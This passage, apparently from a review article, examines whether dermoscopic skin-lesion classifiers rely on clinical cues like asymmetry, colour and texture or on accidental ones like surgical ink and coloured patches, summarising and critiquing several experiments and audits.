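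Shuffling an image's tiles creates false edges, which account for some of the drop in accuracy. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the edges of shuffled tiles over the original image without moving anything. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, while actual shuffling reduced it to 7%. Accuracy also depended on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the right category only had to rank first, accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

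*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) gets a different result by smoothing away texture with a different filter and disrupting shape by shuffling irregular cells. In its tests, convolutional networks still rely more on texture than shape, while transformers use the two almost equally. Part of the dispute is over definitions, because a shuffled piece can contain a whole eye or wheel, which researchers might call either texture or local shape.

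### The same tests on skin images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several medical collections, including DermaMNIST, a set of dermoscopic images with seven diagnoses. Filtering out texture made little difference on DermaMNIST. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections that had colour images. On DermaMNIST, swapping the red, green and blue channels reduced performance more than converting the images to greyscale.

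Texture may still matter for diagnosing moles. The bilateral filter is designed to keep strong edges, such as a thick, dark network line on paler skin, so the coarse-network mole could keep its only unusual feature after filtering.

The network was also weak. It classified 79% of images correctly overall, but its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was only 54%. A better classifier might use textures that this one never learned. Naevi make up about two-thirds of the collection, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a network has lost. Burgert and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing among the seven diagnoses counts as 0 and the original result as 1. If they applied this to overall accuracy, a network that called every lesion a naevus would still score about 0.8.

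Tests that change an image's colours may understate or overstate how much a network depends on colour. Greyscale images keep the difference between black and light brown, which both count as colours in the clinical rules, so the test may understate the network's need for colour. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) found that ordinary greyscale conversion left so much of the skin's darkness in an image that it interfered with an attempt to change the skin colour. The tests may also overstate the need for colour, because a network trained only on colour photographs has never seen a grey or green mole and may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it needed the missing hues.

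### Separating the cues in dermoscopic images

In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) altered every image in six ways and trained a new network on each set of altered images. This reduced the problem of unfamiliar images. Their method measures how much diagnostic information a cue contains, whereas Burgert's test measures how much an already trained network depends on the cue.

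| What remains | How they made it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Scramble all the pixels | The share of dark pixels still gives away the lesion's size |
| Shape | Use software to outline the lesion, and keep only the filled outline | Errors in the outline become errors in the cue |
| Texture | Convert the image to a line sketch, discard patches that cross the outline, and mix the remaining patches of lesion and skin | Streaks at the edge disappear, as does the arrangement of structures |
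| Texture and colour | Do the same without the sketch | The same losses |
| Shape and colour | Scramble the pixels inside and outside the outline separately | The arrangement of colours disappears |
| Texture and shape | Convert the whole image to a line sketch | Smooth areas such as veils fade, but structures keep their positions |

Their images came from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and a collection of 1,011 lesions labelled for the criteria of the 7-point checklist. From each source they made one set with several diagnoses and another with only melanomas and naevi. They trained ResNet-50 ten times on each version, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

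#### Opposite leanings in two collections

Used alone, colour gave better results than shape or texture in every set. Shape was more useful than texture in the 7-point collection but less useful in ISIC. Removing one cue at a time gave the same ranking, except in the two-class ISIC set, where removing texture or shape lowered performance by about the same amount.

Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the amount of data could explain the difference. The two-class ISIC set had 10,543 training images and the 7-point set had 371, which may be too few for a network to learn fine textures. If so, the opposite leanings are weak evidence about the lesions. Researchers could test this by training on 371 ISIC images and seeing whether shape then matters more than texture.

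Removing colour did less harm than colour's strength on its own would suggest. Lucieri and colleagues think shape and texture combine into more informative features than either forms with colour. The table of side effects suggests another possible explanation. The line sketch is the only altered version that keeps structures in their original positions, so it alone preserves much of the pattern asymmetry. It also keeps the streaks at the edge, which the patch versions discard. Either the asymmetry or the streaks could have made up for the missing colour, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

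#### Mixed features and retraining the last layer

Lucieri and colleagues then tested the networks trained on normal photographs on the altered images, and the networks did badly. Networks trained on altered images did better when tested on normal photographs. The researchers conclude that normal training produces "entangled" features, which respond to combinations of cues and work poorly when one is missing. Some of the failure could also be due to how different scrambled pixels and line sketches look from normal photographs.

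To test whether a trained network still carried information about a single cue, they kept its other layers fixed and used the altered images to retrain only the last layer, which turns the features into a diagnosis. If the network then did almost as well as one trained entirely on those images, its fixed layers must already have carried the information.

This recovered colour, texture and shape to a large extent for two-class ISIC, but only colour for the 7-point sets. Pairs of cues were easier to recover than single cues in all four sets. A network trained on a large collection of moles can therefore contain usable information about outline or texture without relying on either cue alone for its normal diagnoses.

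The experiment can't establish where that information came from, because ResNet-50 had learned to detect edges and patterns from the everyday photographs in ImageNet before it was trained on moles. Retraining the last layer of a network trained only on ImageNet would show how much of the information was present before the training on moles.

#### Amplitude and phase

Another experiment used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its peaks. Edges form where the peaks of many waves coincide, so phase carries most of the information about outlines. Amplitude carries more about colour and the amount of detail at each scale.

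Lucieri and colleagues replaced the phase of images with that of random noise, leaving only the amplitude, and trained and tested networks on the results. They then repeated this with the amplitude replaced and the phase kept. For comparison, they included two subsets of ImageNet, Imagenette (easily distinguished objects) and Imagewoof (dog breeds). The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

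| Images | Unaltered | Amplitude only | Phase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point, two classes | 82.01 | 69.71 | 67.66 |
| 7-point, five classes | 69.13 | 36.53 | 45.45 |
| ISIC, two classes | 88.45 | 78.42 | 80.78 |
| ISIC, eight classes | 85.93 | 52.94 | 69.29 |
| Imagenette | 97.77 | 50.28 | 91.98 |
| Imagewoof | 92.53 | 26.86 | 81.53 |

Most of the information in everyday images was in the phase. Accuracy on Imagenette fell by 47 percentage points with amplitude alone but by only 6 with phase alone. The losses on skin images were more even. On two-class ISIC, accuracy fell by 10 points with amplitude alone and by 8 with phase alone. With eight classes, the losses were 33 and 17 points, so phase still mattered more, but a network also needed amplitude.

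The figures for the two-class 7-point set are almost uninformative, although they seem to show an exception in which amplitude matters more. The set has 575 naevi and 252 melanomas, so a program that always answered "naevus" would be right about 69.5% of the time, and neither altered version clearly beat that.

In a skin image, phase captures more than a mole's shape. It also captures the lines of a pigment network, which are edges too, and determines where each structure lies. The experiment is good evidence that moles differ from everyday objects in how their diagnostic information is spread, but it does not show how much of that information comes from outline and how much from texture.

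### Does training a network to favour shape help?

Amplitude-phase recombination, an existing training method, replaces an image's amplitude with that of another image but keeps the original label. The network then has to rely on phase, which is supposed to make it favour shape. Lucieri and colleagues compared this method with its reverse, which replaces the phase but keeps the amplitude and label, and with a mixture of the two.

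| Training | ISIC, two classes | ISIC, eight classes | 7-point, two classes | 7-point, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.45 | 85.93 | 82.01 | 69.13 |
| Favouring phase | 88.62 | 82.79 | 80.40 | 66.05 |
| Favouring amplitude | 89.23 | 84.18 | 82.42 | 67.43 |
| Mixture | 89.16 | 84.22 | 81.50 | 68.62 |

Favouring phase lowered accuracy on three of the four sets. The paper's text reports a drop on all four, but its table shows a slight rise for two-class ISIC. Favouring amplitude raised accuracy on two-class ISIC from 88.45% to 89.23%, the only statistically significant improvement on skin images.

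The improvement is small, about 50 more correct answers among 6,456 test images, and accuracy alone does not show whether those images were of melanomas or naevi. The improvement is also the best result of 12 comparisons, one of which might well pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. In the datasets with more than two diagnoses, every variant did worse than standard training. These differences of up to about 3 points are much smaller than the 8 to 33 points that ISIC networks lost when half of the Fourier information was missing.

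Lucieri and colleagues found that training networks to favour shape did not improve their accuracy on held-back dermoscopy images from the same collections they were trained on. They conclude that the usual preference for shape as a route to robustness does not apply to dermoscopy, but their results support a narrower claim, because robustness to new conditions matters little on such images. Favouring shape could still help with images from another clinic or camera. Ruling that out would require testing the same networks on those images.

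### Transformers and foundation models

Both skin studies used ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Researchers often expect transformers to judge a whole lesion better. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* (2026), for example, argues that convolutional networks struggle with asymmetry because their filters cover small areas. A transformer can compare distant parts of an image directly.

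That ability does not guarantee that a transformer will use the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues tested two transformers of the same size and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The one trained on category labels recognised both images in 24% of the rearranged pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images with text, did so in 78%. DINOv2, another transformer with a high score, did much worse when the researchers prevented distant patches from exchanging information in the middle layers. So some transformers do combine distant parts to recognise objects, but a classifier's design alone does not show that it does the same for moles.

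Many recent classifiers build on foundation models, large networks that have learned general features from huge image collections. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) kept the foundation model DINOv3 unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features from all its layers. This classifier averaged 86.1% accuracy across seven skin diagnoses, compared with 71.1% for a simple classifier that used only the last layer. They then grouped the features into six scales. For each diagnosis, the contributions of the six scales plus a fixed starting value add up exactly to the classifier's score.

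The training used no labels for dermoscopic structures, but a lesion's positions on the six scales predicted which structures dermatologists had marked in it with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. The classifier's evidence therefore has some connection with pigment network, streaks and globules that their association with certain diagnoses does not explain. This result is stronger than showing that a retrained last layer could find the information, because the scales contribute to the actual diagnosis. But 0.69 is modest, and a scale may correlate with globules without detecting them. Huang and colleagues did not test whether removing the structures changed the diagnosis.

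*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) found that adding maps of dermoscopic structures to the images did not improve a network's diagnoses. The paper suggests that the maps may have lacked detail. The result may also be partly because networks already pick up some structures from the pixels.

*Do Segmentation Encoders Learn Diagnostic Representations?* (Guinea-Pérez, Ceressi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to find outlines with DINOv2 on five collections of skin images. DINOv2 scored highest on all five, but its lead over MedSAM2, the better outlining model, was clear on only one. A model trained to find outlines might be expected to do well if a mole's outline were the main cue, but the comparison is weak evidence about cues because a model needs colour and texture to find an outline.

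Dermatology also has its own foundation models, such as the one presented in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Findings from ResNet-50 may not hold for these models, because Burgert's results changed so much when only the training changed.

### How to test for pattern asymmetry

Neither skin study tested pattern asymmetry directly. Lucieri and colleagues define shape as the lesion's size and outline, and Burgert's tile shuffling disrupts both the outline and the interior. A direct test would rearrange the colours and structures inside a mole without changing them or the outline, much as Doshi and colleagues rearranged the same patches into different objects.

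The blotch mole can be used for a simple version of this test. An editor cuts out the dark blotch, fills the gap with matching brown skin, and pastes the blotch back where it was, at the same distance on the opposite side, or in the centre. All three images are edited in the same way. A network that uses pattern asymmetry should give the two images with an off-centre blotch about the same probability of melanoma, and the image with a centred blotch a lower one. A network that uses only small patches should give all three nearly the same probability.

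Moving the blotch to the centre also takes it further from the edge, which might itself affect the classifier's output. A test on the invented lesion from the comparison of the clinical rules avoids this problem. Moving half of the lesion's globules, streaks and grey dots to the opposite side, at the same distance from the edge, lowers the ABCD score enough to change the result to benign, without adding or removing any features. If a classifier's probability of melanoma also falls, and by more than when the whole interior is rotated, the classifier is responding to the arrangement of the features.

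Researchers would need to repeat this on several hundred real lesions and measure the asymmetry of both outline and pattern after each edit. They could measure outline asymmetry from the mirror overlap of the lesion's mask, as *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments* (2026) does, and pattern asymmetry by adding up the differences between each pixel and its mirror image, as *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) does. The sum should leave out any part of the lesion that has no mirror partner, as in the program by Seidenari and colleagues. Making a round and an irregular version of each lesion, each with a symmetric and an asymmetric interior, would then separate the effects of outline and pattern.

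The edited skin has to look real. In *CAMEO* (2026), a skin classifier trained on images with backgrounds replaced by a single flat colour scored 0.79 on ordinary images but 0.56 on images with swapped backgrounds. A version trained with skin-like backgrounds scored 0.81 on the swapped ones. Dermatologists who don't know which images are edited could check for visible seams and confirm that the asymmetry has changed but the structures have not.

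Such a test would show whether a classifier depends on pattern asymmetry but not whether it should, because no pathologist can diagnose an edited mole. To find out whether the cue improves diagnosis, researchers could train one network on normal images and another on images with the interior randomly rearranged inside the same outline. They would then test each network on new lesions prepared like its training images and score its answers against the pathologists' diagnoses of the original moles. If the second network did just as well, the arrangement would add little to what the outline, colours and structures already provide.

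## Whether classifiers use the clinical cues or accidental ones

Editing hundreds of mole images convincingly is slow, so most researchers have used quicker ways to identify a classifier's cues. The most common is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of a photograph by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. A heat map can reveal that a classifier uses a ruler or an ink mark beside a mole, but it cannot show whether the classifier uses asymmetry.

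### Why heat maps miss asymmetry

Suppose one network gives the blotch mole a high probability of melanoma because the blotch is dark, and another does so because the blotch is off centre. Both heat maps would highlight the blotch, although only the second network uses asymmetry. Asymmetry is a relation between the halves of a lesion, so it has no pixels of its own to highlight. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, chose a different method mainly for this reason. Of the 12 features they tested, only the coloured patches beside some moles occupy a region of the image.

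Other cues are nearly as hard to map. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that overall brightness has no location, and that a map highlighting the right object does not show which of its properties mattered. For example, one dark area of a mole may contain a veil, an atypical network and several colours.

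Early studies often overinterpreted the maps. In *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) slid a small window across each photograph, replaced what was under it with values typical of the surrounding pixels, and recorded how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changed. In melanomas, the areas that affected this probability included blue-white veils and dark brown areas without a network, which two dermatologists recognised as signs of melanoma. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's evidence matched dermatologists' criteria. But a blue-white veil is also a patch of blue, and the network may have responded only to the colour. Li and colleagues also didn't ask the dermatologists about randomly chosen patches, many of which might have shown features with clinical names too.

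Some heat maps do not depend on what the network has learned. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which certain maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warns that a map that happens to fit clinical intuition can make doctors trust a fragile model.

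### Comparing moles with the same diagnosis

Reimers and colleagues instead tested whether a feature and the classifier's output remain related among lesions with the same true diagnosis. An ordinary correlation would not show that the classifier uses the feature, because both the feature and the output can depend on the diagnosis. Suppose that 70 of 100 melanomas and 30 of 100 naevi are asymmetric, and that a network ignores asymmetry but uses other cues to give every melanoma a score of 0.8 and every naevus 0.2. The asymmetric lesions would average 0.62 and the symmetric ones 0.38, only because more of the asymmetric ones are melanomas. Among the naevi alone, asymmetry would make no difference to the score. If asymmetric naevi did score higher than symmetric naevi, the diagnosis could not explain the difference.

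Statisticians call this a test of conditional dependence. It checks whether a feature X and the classifier's output Ŷ are dependent given the true diagnosis Y. Reimers and colleagues used three versions because each can miss some forms of dependence. Partial correlation subtracts the average for each diagnosis from X and Ŷ, then tests for a straight-line relation between the remainders. A decision-tree test and a kernel test can also detect curved relations. The researchers counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests were significant at the 1% level.

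The method assumes that, within a diagnosis, the feature is independent of the classifier's other cues, but in real moles it often isn't. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that visual features overlap. If asymmetric naevi also tended to have atypical networks, a classifier that responded only to the networks would still give the asymmetric naevi higher scores. A positive result therefore means that the classifier uses either the feature or something that accompanies it in lesions with the same diagnosis.

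### What the tests found

Reimers and colleagues tested two published designs. They used the first to train some models to detect melanoma and others to detect seborrhoeic keratosis. The second was a reduced version of the ensemble (group of networks) that won the 2019 ISIC challenge. It has a separate output for each of eight diagnoses. The table shows how many outputs used each feature, according to the two-out-of-three rule.

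| Feature | Melanoma models (9) | Keratosis models (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) | All (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Number of dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

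(The paper's text gives slightly higher counts for dermoscopic structures, one melanoma model and four keratosis models, than its table of individual results supports.)

The contrast between the melanoma and keratosis models is encouraging, because asymmetry and border are meant to identify melanoma. But the nine melanoma models use only three network designs, each with three ways of combining its outputs for altered copies of a photograph. They agree partly because they are similar. The ensemble, which was built differently, did not use asymmetry for any diagnosis.

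The counts also do not measure how much a feature matters. Most of the tests used about 10,000 images, enough for a partial correlation to be significant even if the feature explained only about 0.07% of the variation left in the output after controlling for the diagnosis. A tick in the table is therefore much weaker evidence that a feature matters than a large fall in accuracy after removing it.

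The results for the number of structures were odd, because the kernel test found a relation for 20 of the 23 outputs but partial correlation found one for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that having many kinds of structure makes a lesion harder to classify but no more like any one diagnosis. That would differ from the ABCD rule, in which every extra structure counts towards melanoma. The researchers also had only 2,594 images with labelled structures, so tests of this feature could miss weak relations that tests of the other features would detect.

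None of the classifiers was given the patient's age, so any information about it must have come from the photograph, for example from body hair. Whether a classifier seems to use age also depends on how finely the researchers divide the diagnoses. If they controlled only for whether a lesion was melanoma, the non-melanoma group would mix naevi with seborrhoeic keratoses, which are more common in older people. A network that recognised keratoses would then seem to use age.

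The coloured patches come from a study of naevi in children, which supplied more than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in this test. Every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, so a network can lower its training error by classifying any lesion beside a patch as benign. The test makes it likely that the network does this but doesn't prove it, because a network that recognised children's naevi, or the camera used in that study, could give a similar result. Pasting a patch beside a melanoma would show whether the network relies on the patch itself.

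As a check, Reimers and colleagues ran the same tests on four features that should be almost meaningless, such as the angle at which a lesion lies in the photograph. They report only two positive results out of 92, both for the image's number in the ISIC archive. Even these may not be false alarms, because images from one source have consecutive numbers and the ensemble may have picked up differences between clinics or cameras.

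### Asymmetry measured from the outline

The result for asymmetry concerns only the contour. Reimers and colleagues reflected each lesion's mask across an axis and called the lesion symmetric if the overlap was more than 90% of the total area covered by the mask and its reflection. They counted how many of two perpendicular axes met this standard. The blotch mole would count as symmetric across both axes, even though the ABCD rule gives it a point for asymmetry, so the tests provide no direct evidence about pattern asymmetry.

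The border score, 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter, is 1 for a circle and lower for a ragged or elongated outline. B in the dermoscopic ABCD rule scores how abruptly the pigment stops, which this formula does not measure. A ragged outline may also be asymmetric, so the nine positive results for asymmetry and the nine for border may partly reflect the same dependence on the outline.

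One of the supposedly meaningless features casts some doubt even on that dependence. It measures how well the outline matches its mirror image across a randomly chosen pair of axes. A badly lopsided outline matches poorly across any axis, so a network that uses contour asymmetry should respond to this feature too. None of the nine melanoma models responded to it under the two-out-of-three rule, although the kernel test alone found a relation in four. Oval moles may explain why the results for the two features differ, since an oval is symmetric about its long axis but not about a slanting one.

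Researchers still define asymmetry this way. *MelanomaNet* (2025) reports an asymmetry score beside each diagnosis to connect the diagnosis with clinical reasoning, but calculates the score from the mask alone. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains a classifier's answers with sketches, measures border irregularity with the inverse of the formula that Reimers and colleagues used. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) averages the asymmetry of a lesion's shape and the asymmetry of its colours, which is closer to the dermatologists' definition.

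### Why the colour count mattered so little

Only 6 of the 23 outputs used the number of colours, yet the cue-suppression experiments found that colour alone was more informative than shape or texture alone. These results are compatible because they concern different properties. Reimers and colleagues counted how many of the six ABCD colours appeared in the lesion, and a single pixel was enough for a colour to count, so a dark hair or a speck of glare could add one. The count also ignores which colours are present and how much of the lesion they cover. A mole with two shades of brown scores 2, and so does one that is half black and half blue-grey. A network could distinguish these moles by colour alone, and its outputs could still be unrelated to the count.

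The test could also miss a strong cue. If nearly all melanomas had four colours and nearly all naevi had two, the count would hardly vary within either diagnosis, so the test would have little variation to relate to the output. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the low figure may reflect a built-in bias in networks towards shape over colour. A count based on single pixels only weakly supports that idea, especially as the ensemble's outputs for melanoma and naevus passed all three tests for colour.

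### The surgical ink experiment

Changing one thing in a photograph other than the mole avoids most of these problems. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) did this with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. It tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 lesions with and without the ink.

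The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. In a clinic with 980 naevi and 20 melanomas, false alarms would rise from about 156 to 531, if the clinic's naevi resembled those in the study. This probably happened because doctors tend to mark moles they already find suspicious, so ink and melanoma would often appear together in training photographs.

The ink result is stronger evidence of an accidental cue than any of the conditional dependence tests, because each lesion served as its own comparison. But it applies to only one network and one kind of mark. It also does not show that the network ignored the moles, since the network had classified most of the unmarked naevi correctly.

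### Diagnosis with the mole covered up

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs with the lesion blacked out. They first left its silhouette visible, then hid the silhouette behind a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the smaller rectangles so that each would cover about 70% of the image. The networks still classified lesions much better than chance, even when trained on ISIC images and tested on a separate teaching collection. They also did better with only the surrounding skin than with only maps of the lesion's dermoscopic structures.

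Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks were relying on accidental features of the photographs. They compared the networks with 157 German dermatologists, whose AUC of 0.67 the networks exceeded even with most of the image hidden. The dermatologists had assessed a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is unfair to them. The teaching collection also seems unusually easy, because the 7-point scores supplied with it separate its melanomas from its other lesions with an AUC of 0.917.

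In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in the design. Covering a larger lesion takes a larger rectangle, so the photographs still contained information about size. The researchers used the fraction of each image that the rectangle covered as a melanoma score, without a neural network.

| What covers the lesion | AUC of the networks in Bissoto's study | AUC of the covered area alone in Bolelli's study |
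|---|---|---|
| A rectangle fitted to the lesion | 0.774 | 0.715 |
| A rectangle over at least 70% of the image | 0.712 | 0.622 |

Size could therefore explain much of what seemed to be hidden bias, but probably not all of it, because the networks scored higher in both cases, though on different images. The rest could come from rulers, ink or camera differences, or from the skin itself. For example, sun damage around a mole is visible outside the rectangle and is related to melanoma risk.

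The size of a lesion in a photograph is also only partly a clinical cue. Images in these collections have different scales, and few include a ruler. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that melanomas fill more of the image partly because a whole melanoma is hard to fit in the frame. A network that relied on apparent size would use the photographer's framing as well as the lesion's diameter, and a different lens could cause it to misclassify lesions.

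#### Removing one clinical cue at a time

Bolelli and colleagues also altered the clinical features themselves and trained two networks on each version. They tested the networks on 10,426 held-back ISIC images and on 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, altered in the same way. The figures are AUCs.

| Change to the images | EfficientNet-B3, ISIC | EfficientNet-B3, Modena | ResNet-152, ISIC | ResNet-152, Modena |
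|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.798 | 0.957 | 0.787 |
| Lesion made symmetric | 0.945 | 0.769 | 0.919 | 0.734 |
| Border covered by a black line | 0.961 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.756 |
| Converted to greyscale | 0.956 | 0.767 | 0.942 | 0.686 |
| Silhouette only | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.850 | 0.688 |
| Lesions scaled to the same size | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.766 |

Removing any single cue from the ISIC images did little harm to the networks' performance. Bolelli and colleagues retrained the networks each time, so this shows only that the remaining cues were nearly sufficient. For example, size was a fairly good predictor on its own, yet EfficientNet-B3 did slightly better without size differences.

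The symmetric images come closer to testing pattern asymmetry than anything in Reimers's study. Bolelli and colleagues rotated each image at random, kept one quarter of the lesion and mirrored it to make the other three. This removes asymmetry of both contour and pattern, and it caused the largest fall on ISIC images apart from the silhouettes. But it also discards three-quarters of the lesion, including any veil or cluster of grey dots there, so the fall may have little to do with symmetry. A fairer comparison would use images that repeat one quarter of the lesion in an asymmetric arrangement.

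Bolelli and colleagues conclude that claims of strong bias in the ISIC images rest on inconsistent experiments, though they admit they cannot rule it out. Their objection to the covered-mole experiments is sound, but their own results do not show that the networks relied on clinical cues rather than accidental ones. They support their case with heat maps, which they admit are subjective to interpret. Both networks also did far worse on the Modena images, of which only 7% have a ruler, 1.9% have ink and none has a coloured patch. EfficientNet-B3's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.798. Having fewer accidental cues could explain some of that fall, but so could different cameras or harder lesions.

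### Generated images and dermatologists' judgement

Covering or mirroring a lesion tests only cues the researcher has thought of. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, looked for cues without choosing them in advance. They studied five classifiers, including two smartphone apps and a copy of a competition winner. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to make two versions of a photograph, altered just enough for the classifier to label one benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these images in pairs, without knowing which was which, and described the differences in their own words.

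Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. It pushed the answer towards malignancy in every case except one, in which a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs was tested on dermoscopic ones. Three classifiers responded to an atypical pigment network in dermoscopic images. More colours usually pushed the answer towards malignancy, and a blue-white veil had the most effect on the copy of the competition winner. This is further evidence that colour affects classifiers' answers even where a crude colour count does not.

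The dermatologists also described differences outside the lesion. Hair in dermoscopic images usually pushed the classifiers towards benign answers, while a pinker background pushed some towards benign answers and others towards malignant ones. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of pinkness by changing the tint of 20,260 dermoscopic images. A pinker tint made one classifier's answers more benign and one app's more malignant, which matched the results from the generated images. The colour of the light or the camera's settings could therefore change a diagnosis.

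In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin tended to make the classifiers rate a lesion as more likely to be malignant. The generator cannot separate skin tone from poor lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which was responsible. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to how much it matters to the classifier. It may be easier for a generator to darken a mole than to rearrange its structures, and a dermatologist may overlook a subtle change that strongly affects the classifier. This could be why the paper does not list asymmetry among the main cues. The app whose judgements agreed best with the dermatologists' was not the most accurate of the five classifiers, so agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy.

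### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Most of the classifiers in these studies date from 2017 to 2020, but the conditions that produced their accidental cues persist. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) catalogues hair, ink, rulers and dark corners in the ISIC 2019 images, which researchers still use for training. According to *CAMEO*, the shape of the dark corners depends on the dermatoscope, so a network can use it to identify the clinic, which helps predict melanoma because some clinics photograph more melanomas than others.

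Networks do use accidental cues. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, published in 2025, examines a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019. It groups heat maps of many melanoma images by similarity instead of interpreting them one at a time. In one unusual group, the dark ring around the field of view had influenced the network's classification. Heat maps work well for finding this cue because the ring has a fixed location.

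General-purpose models that accept both images and text need different methods. Janizek and colleagues find the direction inside the model that corresponds to a named concept, then measure how a small step in that direction changes the probability of "malignant". They tested the method on simple artificial images, using models trained to treat one feature as evidence against a label, but in the test images that feature appeared with the label. Their method identified the feature's true effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between the images and the answers. The correlation method scored lower because it picked up the association in the test images rather than the one the model had learned.

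Holding the diagnosis constant, as Reimers and colleagues did, also avoids that mistake. Neither approach is a complete solution for moles. Janizek and colleagues' method failed on concepts of position, such as whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, so it may also be unreliable for pattern asymmetry.

#### Testing the audit itself

The most thorough recent audit is by Rahman and colleagues. They trained an image generator with seven controls, one for each item on the 7-point checklist. Turning up one control while holding the others fixed should add the corresponding feature to a mole. They first checked whether the method could find a known cue by training classifiers to detect a single checklist feature and testing whether the audit identified it.

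The first attempt failed because a classifier meant to detect blue-white veil responded more to the controls for blood vessels and pigmentation. The images chosen to have more veil differed from the others much more in their blood vessels than in their veils. Rahman and colleagues then matched the training images so that they differed mainly in the intended feature, and the audit identified that feature in all 16 classifiers. An established method that looks for concepts inside the network, as Janizek's does, identified it in 11 of them.

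They also tested 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned what a melanoma looks like. Even these gave statistically significant responses to some controls, so significance alone is poor evidence that a classifier uses a clinical cue. This weakens the older counts of Reimers and colleagues, who had tested meaningless features on real classifiers but had not checked how classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses respond to real features.

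The pigmentation control passed this stricter comparison. Turning it up raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images and all 6 trained on another collection, HAM10000. The response was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. For the ISIC classifiers, the average increase multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. Turning up the regression control also raised the ISIC classifiers' scores, but the effect did not carry over to the HAM10000 classifiers.

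Even the pigmentation result does not isolate one clinical feature. Turning up the pigmentation control also added signs of streaks and blue-white veil, and by the researchers' measure, the veil increased more than irregular pigmentation did. The classifiers may have responded to any of these features, or to the mole being darker. The generated images are only 128 pixels wide, so they can show only limited fine texture. The network used to check them could barely distinguish atypical from typical pigment networks in photographs from another clinic, with an AUC of 0.58. Because the 7-point checklist has no item for asymmetry, the audit has no control that adjusts it.

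## Ways of making a classifier use clinical cues, and what they cost

Audits look for a classifier's cues after training, but developers can also restrict the cues beforehand in four main ways. The strictest is to give the classifier only measurements of clinical features, such as the ABCD items. A concept model uses the whole photograph but must derive its diagnosis from named criteria. In joint training, a network learns to predict both the criteria and the diagnosis, but the diagnosis need not depend on the criteria. An explanation penalty discourages a network from using certain parts of the photograph, such as a coloured patch, but doesn't restrict how it uses the rest.

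### Classifying from computed ABCD scores

For *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, published in January 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa wrote software that scores the four ABCD items, using simple rules about pixels rather than dermatologists' scores. They used 1,000 images from HAM10000, half of which show malignant lesions.

| Item | How the software scores it | How this differs from the clinical rule |
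|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Folds the lesion's mask along two axes and adds a point for each axis with a mismatch of more than 15% | Ignores colours and structures |
| Border | Compares the brightness just inside and just outside the edge in eight places | Checks eight spots instead of eight whole segments |
| Colour | Sorts the pixels into up to five groups and counts the large, distinct ones | Counts any distinct shades, not six named colours |
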